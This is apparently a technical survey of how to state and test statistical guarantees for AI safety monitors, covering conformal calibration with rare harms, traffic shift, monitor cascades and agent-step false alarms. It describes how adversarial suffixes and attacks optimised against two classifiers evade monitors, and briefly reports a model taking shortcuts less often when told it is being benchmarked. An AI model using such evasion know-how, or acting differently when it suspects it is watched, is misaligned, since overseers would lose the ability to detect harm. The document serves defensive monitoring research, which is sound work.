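A useful statement names the risk, its level, the confidence, the cases it applies to and the coverage. Suppose the operator of monitor B fixes its thresholds and then tests them on 1,200 independent harmful exchanges, of which B releases six. The 95% upper bound is just under 1%, so the operator could write:

"With 95% confidence, monitor B by itself releases at most 1% of harmful exchanges like the 1,200 we sampled from last month's traffic. It decides 79.9% of all exchanges and 10% of harmful ones by itself."

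The words "by itself" exclude reviewers' mistakes, and the two coverage figures show how far B's low miss rate depends on escalation.

Naming the risk includes saying who or what judges harm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) rewrites a model's output as it appears and certifies an upper bound on the risk, defined as 1 minus the probability that its own safety classifier assigns to "safe". If the classifier mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, the reply counts as low risk, so the certified bound may not hold for harm as people judge it.

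If the operator had used conformal risk control, the guarantee would hold "on average over possible calibration sets" rather than "with 95% confidence". Well-calibrated confidence scores support neither claim. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which describes a small model that hands difficult steps to a larger one, notes that, in its own system, good calibration on average does not bound the probability of sending a given step to the wrong model.

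## Where guarantees fail for rare harms and changing traffic

The operator of monitor B could state a guarantee in one sentence because the test used 1,200 independent harmful exchanges from recent traffic. Many operators have only a handful of harmful examples, so their guarantee may be valid but useless. Traffic can also change after calibration, and the guarantee may then no longer hold.

### How an overall guarantee can miss every harmful case

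Standard conformal prediction limits errors over all cases together. Let π be the base rate, and let C_h and C_b be the conformal coverage of harmful and benign cases. A guarantee at an allowed error rate α means that

π × C_h + (1 − π) × C_b ≥ 1 − α.

C_b cannot exceed 1, so the benign cases contribute at most 1 − π to the total. The harmful cases must supply the rest, so π × C_h ≥ π − α. Dividing by π gives a floor, which Li and colleagues derive in their study of hospital triage:

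C_h ≥ max(0, 1 − α/π).

In the running example, the base rate π is 0.1%. With α at 10%, 1 − α/π is −99, so the floor is zero. The guarantee allows 100,000 wrong prediction sets a day, and all 1,000 harmful exchanges could be among them. The floor is above zero only when α is smaller than π.

Monitor A's results fit this pattern if we treat a release as the set "benign", a block as the set "harmful" and an escalation as the set containing both labels. A makes 200 errors in a million exchanges, so its overall conformal coverage is 99.98%. From that figure alone, one could conclude that A's conformal coverage of harmful exchanges is at least 80%, and it is in fact 90%. The program that releases everything has a conformal coverage of 99.9% overall but zero for harmful exchanges.

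A much stricter overall target would protect harmful cases, but it wouldn't reduce the labelling needed. Guaranteeing 90% conformal coverage of harmful exchanges this way would require an overall α of 0.01%, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration cases. A random sample of that size contains about ten harmful exchanges, while calibrating on harmful exchanges alone requires nine.

### How close real systems come to the floor

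The floor is the worst case, but rare classes often end up near it. A pooled threshold, calculated from all calibration cases together, depends mostly on the common class. Models also tend to give rare cases a low probability of belonging to the rare class, so these cases have high surprise scores and make up much of the permitted error.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this on four public datasets used in drug discovery. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and set a 90% target for conformal coverage. The floors below follow from the class counts they report:

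| Task | Share in rare class | Floor for rare class | Measured, pooled threshold | Measured, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an enzyme (BACE) | 45.7% | 78% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Entering the brain (BBBP) | 23.5% | 57% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Triggering a stress response (Tox21) | 16.2% | 38% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Failing a trial for toxicity (ClinTox) | 7.6% | 0% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

On Tox21, the measured figure is less than one percentage point above the floor. Almost all the errors the guarantee allowed fell on the rare class.

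Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov explain the pattern with an identity. If overall conformal coverage is exactly T, then

T − C_h = (C_b − T) × (1 − π) / π.

The rare class's shortfall from overall coverage equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of their sizes. On BBBP, overall conformal coverage was 90.2% and the common class had 98.1%, a surplus of 7.9 points. Multiplying by the ratio of 3.26 predicts a shortfall of about 26 points, and the measured shortfall was 25.4. In the running example the ratio is 999, so overall conformal coverage can be 90% with zero coverage for harmful exchanges and 90.09% for benign ones, a surplus too small to notice on a dashboard.

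A well-calibrated model can have this problem too. The random forest's calibration error on BBBP was only 0.041. A neural network that reads molecular structure directly covered the rare class about as poorly as the forest did, with conformal coverage of 63.3%.

### The lung-cancer triage audit

Li and colleagues examined how the errors would affect decisions about patients. They took a model trained on one group of people with lung cancer and applied it to another group of 123, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within two years. The software could release a patient without review only if the prediction set contained "survives" and nothing else. The study was retrospective, so the results did not affect any patient's care.

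They split the 123 patients at random into three parts, and repeated this 200 times:

1. With 31 patients, they corrected the model's scores for the new group's death rate, by adding one constant to the log-odds of every score so that the average predicted risk matched the observed rate.
2. With another 31, they set a pooled conformal threshold with α at 10%.
3. On the remaining 61, they counted whom the rule would release.

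After the correction, the share of patients sent to review fell from 100% to 42.5%, while overall conformal coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the rule released 39% of the patients who went on to die, and conformal coverage of that group fell from 100% to 61%. The floor at this death rate is 56%. A hospital tracking only the review rate and overall coverage would have welcomed the change and missed the loss of coverage among patients who died.

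The scores carried some information. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have released about 57% of those who died. But about 15% of the patients released using the scores died within two years, compared with 22.8% of the whole group, and that rate is too high to justify skipping review.

A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of those who died, both with and without corrected scores, so the correction is not the root of the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 28 deaths. In the worst 5% of the random splits, the corrected rule released at least 77% of the patients who died.

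### Separate thresholds need enough harmful examples

The usual remedy is class-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates one threshold from harmful cases and another from benign ones, so that each class has its own guarantee. In the table above, this brought the rare class to about 90% or higher on all four drug-discovery tasks.

Class-wise calibration also sends more cases to review. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, measured this on 15 datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. With a 90% target, class-wise calibration raised average conformal coverage of the rare class from 30.5% to 92.2%, but it also raised the escalation rate from 12.5% to 38.3%.

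Whether that is worthwhile depends on the loss assigned to a review. Singh and colleagues set the loss at 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss. In their summary, the average loss per case is 0.143 for class-wise calibration and 0.340 for a threshold that is tuned to those losses and never escalates. The first figure appears to include no loss for reviews, since the same summary lists a loss of only 0.021 for a variant that escalates 71.9% of cases. If so, class-wise calibration has the lower average loss only while the loss for a review is below (0.340 − 0.143) / 0.383, or about half the loss for a false alarm.

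With very few harmful examples, class-wise calibration cannot release anything. The threshold for the harmful label is the surprise score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among n harmful calibration cases. That position does not exist when

n ≤ ⌈1/α⌉ − 2.

With α at 10%, the minimum calibration size from the previous section is nine harmful examples. An operator with eight or fewer must include "harmful" in every prediction set, so the monitor can never release a case by itself.

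The lung-cancer audit ran into this limit. A calibration set of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, two fewer than the rule needs. Class-wise calibration cut the share of deaths released from 39% to 1.7%, but it sent 95.6% of patients to review. Li and colleagues therefore read the result as a sign of missing data and not as successful automation. They then varied the size of the calibration set, using 1,000 new random splits for each size:

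| Calibration patients | Average deaths among them | Chance of eight or fewer | Sent to review | Share of deaths released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 31 | 7.1 | 76.6% | 95.2% | 2.0% |
| 45 | 10.2 | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.1% |
| 61 | 13.9 | 1.0% | 85.1% | 6.6% |

With 61 calibration patients, the rule almost always had enough deaths to set a threshold, yet it still sent 85% of patients to review. This is partly because, with 9 to 18 harmful examples and α at 10%, the formula sets the threshold at the most surprising one, so the rule releases only cases that score below every harmful example in the calibration set. It needs at least 19 examples before it can ignore the most surprising one. With n harmful examples, a threshold set this way misses on average 1 in n + 1 future harmful cases. For 14 deaths that is 6.7%, close to the 6.6% in the table. The rest of the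 reviews probably occur because the model gives many survivors scores similar to those of patients who died.

A threshold that depends on one example is also sensitive to labelling errors. In the running example, an operator needs a random sample of about 13,000 exchanges to have a 90% chance of finding at least nine harmful ones. If labellers wrongly mark one benign exchange in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about 13 false examples to roughly 13 real ones. One of the false examples is likely to have a very low harm score, and a threshold set by that example would send nearly all traffic to review. Before the operator relies on the threshold, someone should check every harmful label near it.

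Operators can get harmful examples more cheaply from public benchmarks or from testers paid to attack the system. This eases the shortage, but the guarantee then applies to harmful cases like these, which may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones real users send.

### When traffic changes after calibration

Traffic can stop being exchangeable with the calibration cases in different ways, and some are less serious than others.

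Class-wise guarantees still hold when harm becomes more common, as long as harmful and benign cases each look the same as before, because each guarantee covers a single class. Suppose the base rate in the running example rises from 0.1% to 1%. Monitor A still misses 10% of harmful exchanges, so a guarantee on its miss rate would hold. But its generalised risk rises from 0.02% to about 0.11%, so a guarantee on overall errors would fail.

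Changes in what harmful cases look like are harder to handle. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether software can notice such changes without labels and then repair the prediction sets. The detector keeps the most recent 100 or 200 harm scores and compares them with a fixed reference sample. At each possible score, it calculates the share of recent cases at or below that score and the share of reference cases at or below it. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two shares exceeds a threshold. (This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.)

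Each test run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish or jailbreaks from public collections. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, type of change, random seed and window size. In 86.8% of them, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. The detector eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms.

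These tests are much easier than live monitoring because, as Leong notes, the streams switched from harmless reference prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with smaller changes, the detector caught 80% of changes only once the new kind of prompt made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. A service with a million exchanges a day receives that many in 80 seconds, so the delay hardly matters, but the sensitivity does because 4% is 40 times the base rate in the running example. An attack that doubled the number of harmful exchanges would raise their share of traffic by only a tenth of a percentage point.

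Ordinary variety in traffic can also look like a change. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Operators should therefore build the reference sample from their own mixed traffic.

### Repairing the prediction sets by reweighting

After an alarm, an operator can try to adapt the old calibration set to the new traffic. The usual method weights each calibration case by how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before, then recalculates the conformal threshold. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the same input would still receive the same label. In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights. Leong did this by training a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal activations,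 and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

These are the results for reworded harmful prompts, with a 90% target:

| Safety classifier | Conformal coverage before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting clearly helped only DeBERTa. For the other three, the weighting model could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, because activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the samples contained only a few hundred prompts. It therefore classified every calibration case as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the minimum weight. Equal weights leave the threshold almost unchanged, and the software gives no warning that reweighting has failed.

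Leong then compressed the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights. On the public jailbreaks, this brought conformal coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of change, so it is unclear whether compression would help with rewordings, where the losses were largest.

The results in the table probably reflect the problem of rare harms as much as changing traffic, because all the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. A threshold calculated without harmful examples would give no guarantee for harmful cases even if traffic never changed. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. A higher threshold adds labels to more sets, so some of the recovered conformal coverage may have come from escalating more cases.

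Reweighting is therefore best treated as a stopgap. A detector can show that scores have changed, but not whether the monitor has become less accurate. After an alarm, the operator needs new labels and should stop quoting the old guarantee until they arrive.

### Attackers and models that react to the monitor

An attacker has reason to make harmful inputs look ordinary to the monitor, which also hides them from a detector that reads only the monitor's scores. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts that ended in text optimised to fool DeBERTa. Most received a harm score of about 0.01, close to the scores of harmless prompts. The detector reading DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. These runs show clearly how the attack evades detection, but they all reused the same 22 prompts, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 40 separate tests.

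A second classifier can help if the attacker did not optimise against it. Llama Guard gave the same 22 prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for ordinary prompts. In a larger test, Leong compared DeBERTa with two other classifiers on 49 harmful prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack. Disagreement with Llama Guard identified 37 of them (75.5%), and disagreement with Text-Moderation identified 46 (93.9%). An operator could escalate every prompt on which the two classifiers being compared disagree.

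This protection weakens once the attacker knows about the second classifier. When Leong optimised the attack against two related classifiers at once, with full access to both, 11 of 20 prompts ended with both scores below 0.5. Detection rates measured on attackers who ignore the second classifier therefore may not hold for attackers who target it.

The monitored model can cause a similar problem if it suspects it is being tested and behaves differently while an operator collects calibration data. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In a small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark.

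### False alarms per step and per task

A guarantee can also cover the wrong unit. Suppose a monitor checks every step an agent takes, and an alarm at any step stops the whole task. If the false-alarm rate per step is p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If steps are independent, a 5% chance of an alarm at each step gives a 23% chance of at least one alarm over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Real steps are rarely independent. Over ten steps, the true figure can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task sets it off twice. Gao concludes that more data on individual steps cannot determine this figure, because it depends on how alarms cluster within tasks.

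The same calculation applies to conversations. Monitor A blocks or escalates about 2% of benign exchanges, and monitor B about 20%. If these interruptions were independent across exchanges, A would interrupt 18% of benign ten-exchange conversations and B would interrupt 89%.

Misses also add up when an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through at A's miss rate of 10%, and about a 5% chance at B's 0.5%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably do better.

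To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% over ten independent steps, an operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. Calibrating on the highest score from each benign task is safer because it requires no assumption about how steps are related. Schirmer and colleagues' whole-output calibration follows the same principle.

### The probe audit

Gao applied this approach to the probes tested on AgentDojo. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe attempt, meaning one in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions. Of the 82 cases in the final test, 75 included at least one safe attempt, 38 included at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 included both.

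One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, so a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But the probe detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the alarm threshold Gao had set in advance to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases. It detected four at the threshold meant to allow 10%.

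A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful cases at a strict threshold. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and benign cases, while detection at a strict threshold depends on the few benign cases with the highest scores. If 8% of benign cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 8% detects no harmful cases.

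Two other monitors instead raised too many false alarms. One used activations from the end of the request, and the other combined them with features of the visible text. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, they raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. They detected over half of the unsafe cases, but an operator who had planned for 10% would have had about twice as many false alarms as expected.

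Chance is an unlikely explanation. The calibration data gave a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the activation monitor's false-alarm rate. Gao calculates that, if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Both sets used the same agent, monitor and attack, but different user tasks. The change in tasks apparently broke the guarantee, which suggests that operators should recalibrate when customers start using an agent for new kinds of work.

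Gao had decided beforehand that the audit needed at least 40 unsafe cases. It had 38, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. The audit also counts ten attempts per case, which makes false alarms more likely than for an agent that runs once. Probes did better on a test of predicting whether a model would refuse a request. A monitor combining activations and text had an AUROC of 0.935 there and, at the 5% threshold, detected 72% of refusals, with false alarms on 2.4% of the other requests.

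Developers who choose a monitor by AUROC can even pick the worse one. In an exploratory test on the same refusal data, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected more refusals (81% against 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% against 8.7%).

### Are the theorems at fault?

Defenders of conformal methods can reply that none of this contradicts the mathematics. Li and colleagues describe their triage result as "not a violation of conformal validity" but a mismatch between the guarantee and what it means to release a patient. The theorem guaranteed 90% conformal coverage over all patients, and the software achieved 91%. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also note that the difference between overall and class-wise guarantees is well known. On this view, the mistake is controlling overall errors when the danger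 is a missed harm, or alarms per step when an alarm affects the whole task.

The reply is right about rare classes and units. Operators can choose the harmful outcome and the unit first, then calibrate on those. The reply is less reassuring about changing traffic. Gao chose a sensible unit and a suitable procedure, but false alarms still came out at nearly twice the limit. This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumption was false, but an operator facing attackers cannot make that assumption true by choosing a different risk to control.

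## Escalating to a stronger model

The guarantees in the last two sections cover only the cases that a monitor decides by itself. Many operators send the escalated cases to a second monitor that is more accurate but too expensive to run on all traffic. This arrangement is a cascade, like Jung and colleagues' sequence of three judges.

A two-stage cascade works like this:

1. A cheap monitor gives every exchange a harm score.
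2. Exchanges whose scores fall in a chosen band go to a costlier monitor.
3. The costlier monitor reads them, sometimes writing out its reasoning first.
4. The system releases or blocks each one, using either the second monitor's verdict or a combination of both scores.

### Which scores to escalate

In one common design, the band contains everything suspicious, so the first monitor can release an exchange but never block one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a cascade, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

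| Test | First stage | Whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it can only clear flags, so it can't lower the miss rate. It cleared about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the synthetic ones. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from 52 actions (95% interval roughly 8% to 30%). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that later changes cut misses from 12% to 7% on attacks built by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Those attacks are synthetic too, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic.

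The other design is the two-threshold rule that monitors A and B use, which escalates only the uncertain middle. To compare the designs, suppose an operator puts a second monitor behind A. If it read all 1,000 harmful exchanges, it would wrongly release 80 of them: 30 of the 100 that A releases, 40 of the 400 that A escalates and 10 of the 500 that A blocks. It would also block 200 of the 19,980 benign exchanges that A escalates, and 30 of the 100 that A blocks. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.)

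| Daily result | Escalate the middle | Escalate everything suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the second monitor reads | 20,380 | 20,980 |
| Harmful exchanges released | 140 | 150 |
| Benign exchanges blocked | 300 | 230 |

Having the second monitor also review the exchanges that A blocks adds only 3% to its work. This unblocks 70 benign exchanges but releases 10 more harmful ones, which does more harm than good if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

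### Cost and miss rate of the whole system

Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of one reading by the first and second monitors, and let e be the escalation rate. The first monitor reads every case and the second reads a share e of them, so

cost per case = c₁ + e × c₂.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, uses this formula to find the break-even point. A cascade is cheaper than running the second monitor on every case when e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first monitor costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money when it escalates fewer than two thirds of cases.

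At that price, a cascade behind A costs as much per exchange as 0.333 + 0.020 = 0.354 second-stage readings, and one behind B costs as much as 0.534. B escalates ten times as many exchanges, but its cascade costs only 51% more because the first stage accounts for most of the total. If the first stage cost almost nothing, the totals would be 0.020 and 0.201, and B's cascade would cost ten times as much as A's.

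For the miss rate, let r be the share of harmful cases that the first monitor releases, h the share it escalates, and m the share of those escalated harmful cases that the second monitor releases. Then

system miss rate = r + h × m.

For A, this gives 10% + 40% × 10% = 14%. As in the ten-request example, the system's miss rate can't fall below the first monitor's own miss rate, r. The system's false alarm rate is likewise the share of benign cases that the first monitor blocks plus the share that it escalates and the second monitor then blocks.

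If the second monitor ran on all traffic, it would miss only 8% of harmful exchanges. It would catch 70 of the 100 that A releases, but miss 10 that A blocks. The operator therefore accepts 60 more misses a day in exchange for much lower computing costs.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that a cascade can be more accurate than its second stage only if the first stage keeps and gets right some cases that the second would get wrong. Such cases were scarce in its tests of Jev, the probability model from the first section. On the test sets that used graded scales, even the best cascade for each set had at most 14.

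### Errors that both stages make

Multiplying the two monitors' miss rates understates the cascade's miss rate, because the harmful exchanges that A releases never reach the second monitor. In the example, multiplying gives 10% × 8% = 0.8%, or eight harmful exchanges a day, but the cascade releases 140, including 100 that A releases without escalating.

Multiplying the two miss rates is more appropriate when both monitors read every exchange and the system releases only what both would release. Even then, the example has 30 misses instead of the eight that multiplication predicts. The second monitor misses 8% of all harmful exchanges but 30% of those that A releases, because harmful exchanges that are hard for one monitor to detect are often hard for the other.

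Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this overlap. They apply it to pairs of models that both accept a false claim, but it holds for any two yes-or-no errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors have miss rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.5% of cases. This joint miss rate rises to its maximum of 5% if the weaker monitor repeats every error of the better one. The individual miss rates therefore don't determine the joint rate, which can be up to ten times what independence would predict.

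Real monitors can fall well inside that range. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested monitors on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their errors had been independent, only 1.1% would have got past both, so the results imply a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules did much better as a partner. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and Yang observed 1.3%. However, the developers had tuned or patched the rules using most of these actions. On 87 actions from unfamiliar domains, the rules missed more than half, and their errors overlapped more with the judges'. There was also no attacker trying to get past both layers.

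Choosing a second monitor from another developer seems to help less than choosing a different kind of monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes on models from the same family with pairs on models from different families. For one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

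Shared errors also matter for false alarms. When a cascade escalates everything suspicious, it blocks a benign exchange only if both monitors flag it. Suppose the second monitor in the example blocks 0.1% of benign exchanges when tested alone. A flags about 2% of them, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 20 false alarms a day. The table above shows 230, because the second monitor is most likely to block the same exchanges that A flags.

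A stage's accuracy measured alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But the pack caught nothing that any stack of three judges had let through.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) argues that retraining the first monitor on cases the second has approved teaches the first to repeat exactly the errors the second can't catch. Correcting those errors requires independent labels.

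### Making the first stage nearly free

The compute a cascade uses depends on how much each stage needs and how much traffic is escalated. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which covers detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, began with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt. It then introduced a cascade that escalates everything suspicious to a second stage. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic.

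In units of one second-stage reading, each exchange cost 0.333 for the first stage plus 0.100 for escalation, or 0.433 in total. The first stage accounted for about 77% of that, so escalating nothing would have saved only 23%, and any larger saving would have required a cheaper first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe. The probe reads activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute of its own. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula puts compute at about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

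The final system used about 40 times less computing than the original single classifier. A factor of three in that reduction came from updating the classifier model and its software, not from the cascade.

The second stage doesn't simply overrule the probe. For each escalated exchange, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

where both scores are logits, the numbers that the function σ from the first section turns into probabilities. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the final logit is 0.75, or a harm probability of 68%. The classifier alone would have given 12%. Combining the scores makes sense if the monitors notice different things. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either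 monitor alone.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% in an earlier paper on the previous generation, but their own comparison gives 0.073% for that generation and 0.036% for the cascade without the probe. The final system would therefore refuse somewhat more often than the cascade without the probe, but use an eighth of the compute. These rates include requests the system was right to refuse, so they are not quite false-alarm rates.

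Paid attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. They had found five serious weaknesses in the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts. The final system's rate is lower, but these counts are too small to show that it is more robust.

### When a second opinion improves the decision

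*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt, and the cascade escalates a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model, only if its score falls between two thresholds, where the probe is uncertain. The method for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every prompt to Flash. It then returns prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. Some of these changes reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash gets wrong.

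At the best setting, the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. This may be because the two monitors have different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attackers' requests that used known jailbreak techniques, while Flash missed 8.7%. For requests disguised as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Escalating more prompts than at the best setting raised the error.

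The result is encouraging but uncertain. Most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared have overlapping error bars, and the researchers identified the best one from results on the test data, which tends to overstate its performance. The error is also a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a miss.

The cost figure of one fiftieth also needs explaining. If escalated prompts were of average length, sending 8% of all prompts to Flash would cost at least 8%, or about one twelfth, of what Flash alone costs. One fiftieth is possible if the escalated prompts are much shorter than average, since some test prompts ran to about 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). An appendix also puts the escalation rate at the best setting closer to 3%. Operators should measure the cost directly, because the escalation rate doesn't account for prompt length.

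A cascade can also do worse than its second stage, as Mayoral-Vilches found in October 2026 with a small cybersecurity model that serves as both stages. In its fast mode, the model returns a probability without writing anything. In its slow mode, it writes an answer. The test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones:

| Method | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged | Requests the slow mode read |
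|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, flagging at 0.3 | 11.1% | 6.7% | none |
| Fast mode, flagging at 0.2 | 4.5% | 16.2% | none |
| Cascade | 5.6% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Slow mode alone | 3.4% | 14.3% | all |

The slow mode alone made fewer errors of both kinds than the cascade. The cascade raised only one more false alarm, but it missed about 43 more harmful requests. The cascade's advantage was that the slow mode had to read only a third of the requests.

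The choice of thresholds probably contributed to the poor result. The cascade escalated scores from 0.3 to 0.7 but flagged all other scores of 0.2 or higher, so it flagged requests between 0.2 and 0.3 without consulting the slow mode. The fast mode's figures imply that about 20 benign requests fell in that range, which would be roughly two thirds of the cascade's false alarms. Compared with flagging every score of 0.2 or higher, consulting the slow mode removed about three false alarms and added about 22 misses.

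The 34% escalation rate also comes from a test in which nine in ten requests were harmful. On a subset in which 59% were harmful, the cascade escalated 25%. The rate would probably be even lower on traffic that is almost entirely benign.

Mayoral-Vilches concludes from a range of tasks that cascades work best when the two stages are about equally good and err on different cases. In a search for security flaws in code, accuracy averaged over flawed and sound code was 84.1% for the fast mode, 88.8% for the slow mode and 90.2% for the cascade. When the task was to detect whether a model had refused a request, the fast mode was right 96.5% of the time and the slow mode about 77%. The cascade scored only 82.3%, because it escalated cases to the less accurate slow mode.

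This is a problem for any rule that escalates whatever the first monitor finds uncertain. Uncertainty indicates that the first monitor may be wrong, but not that the second would be right. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) therefore trains an extra probe to predict how much calling the expensive monitor would improve the score. On four safety datasets, this did better than escalating by uncertainty across much of the budget range. It also found worthwhile escalations in groups of cases where the expensive monitor was worse on average. For the same reason, *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) notes that a first stage's AUROC doesn't determine how accurate a cascade will be at a given cost.

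### Figures to report for each stage

Someone assessing a cascade needs enough information to recalculate its cost and error rates for their own traffic. A report should give:

- the shares of harmful and benign cases that the first stage releases, blocks and escalates
- the share of escalated harmful cases that the second stage releases, and the share of escalated benign cases that it blocks
- the second stage's error rates when it reads every test case, which show what the cascade gives up to save money
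- the measured cost of each stage, including any delay for the user
- the miss rate and false-alarm rate of the whole system.

A general test set isn't enough to measure the second stage, because the escalated cases may be much harder or easier. In the example, the second monitor misses 8% of all harmful exchanges, 10% of those in A's middle band and 2% of those A would block.

The second stage may also abstain, and the report should count those cases separately. Yang's judges could refer an action to a person, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses. The choice also changed how much the rules added to the four possible stacks of three judges. In total, the rules caught 31 actions that the stacks had missed if referrals counted as catches, and 86 if they counted as misses. Adding a fourth judge caught 21 or 22, depending on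 the count.

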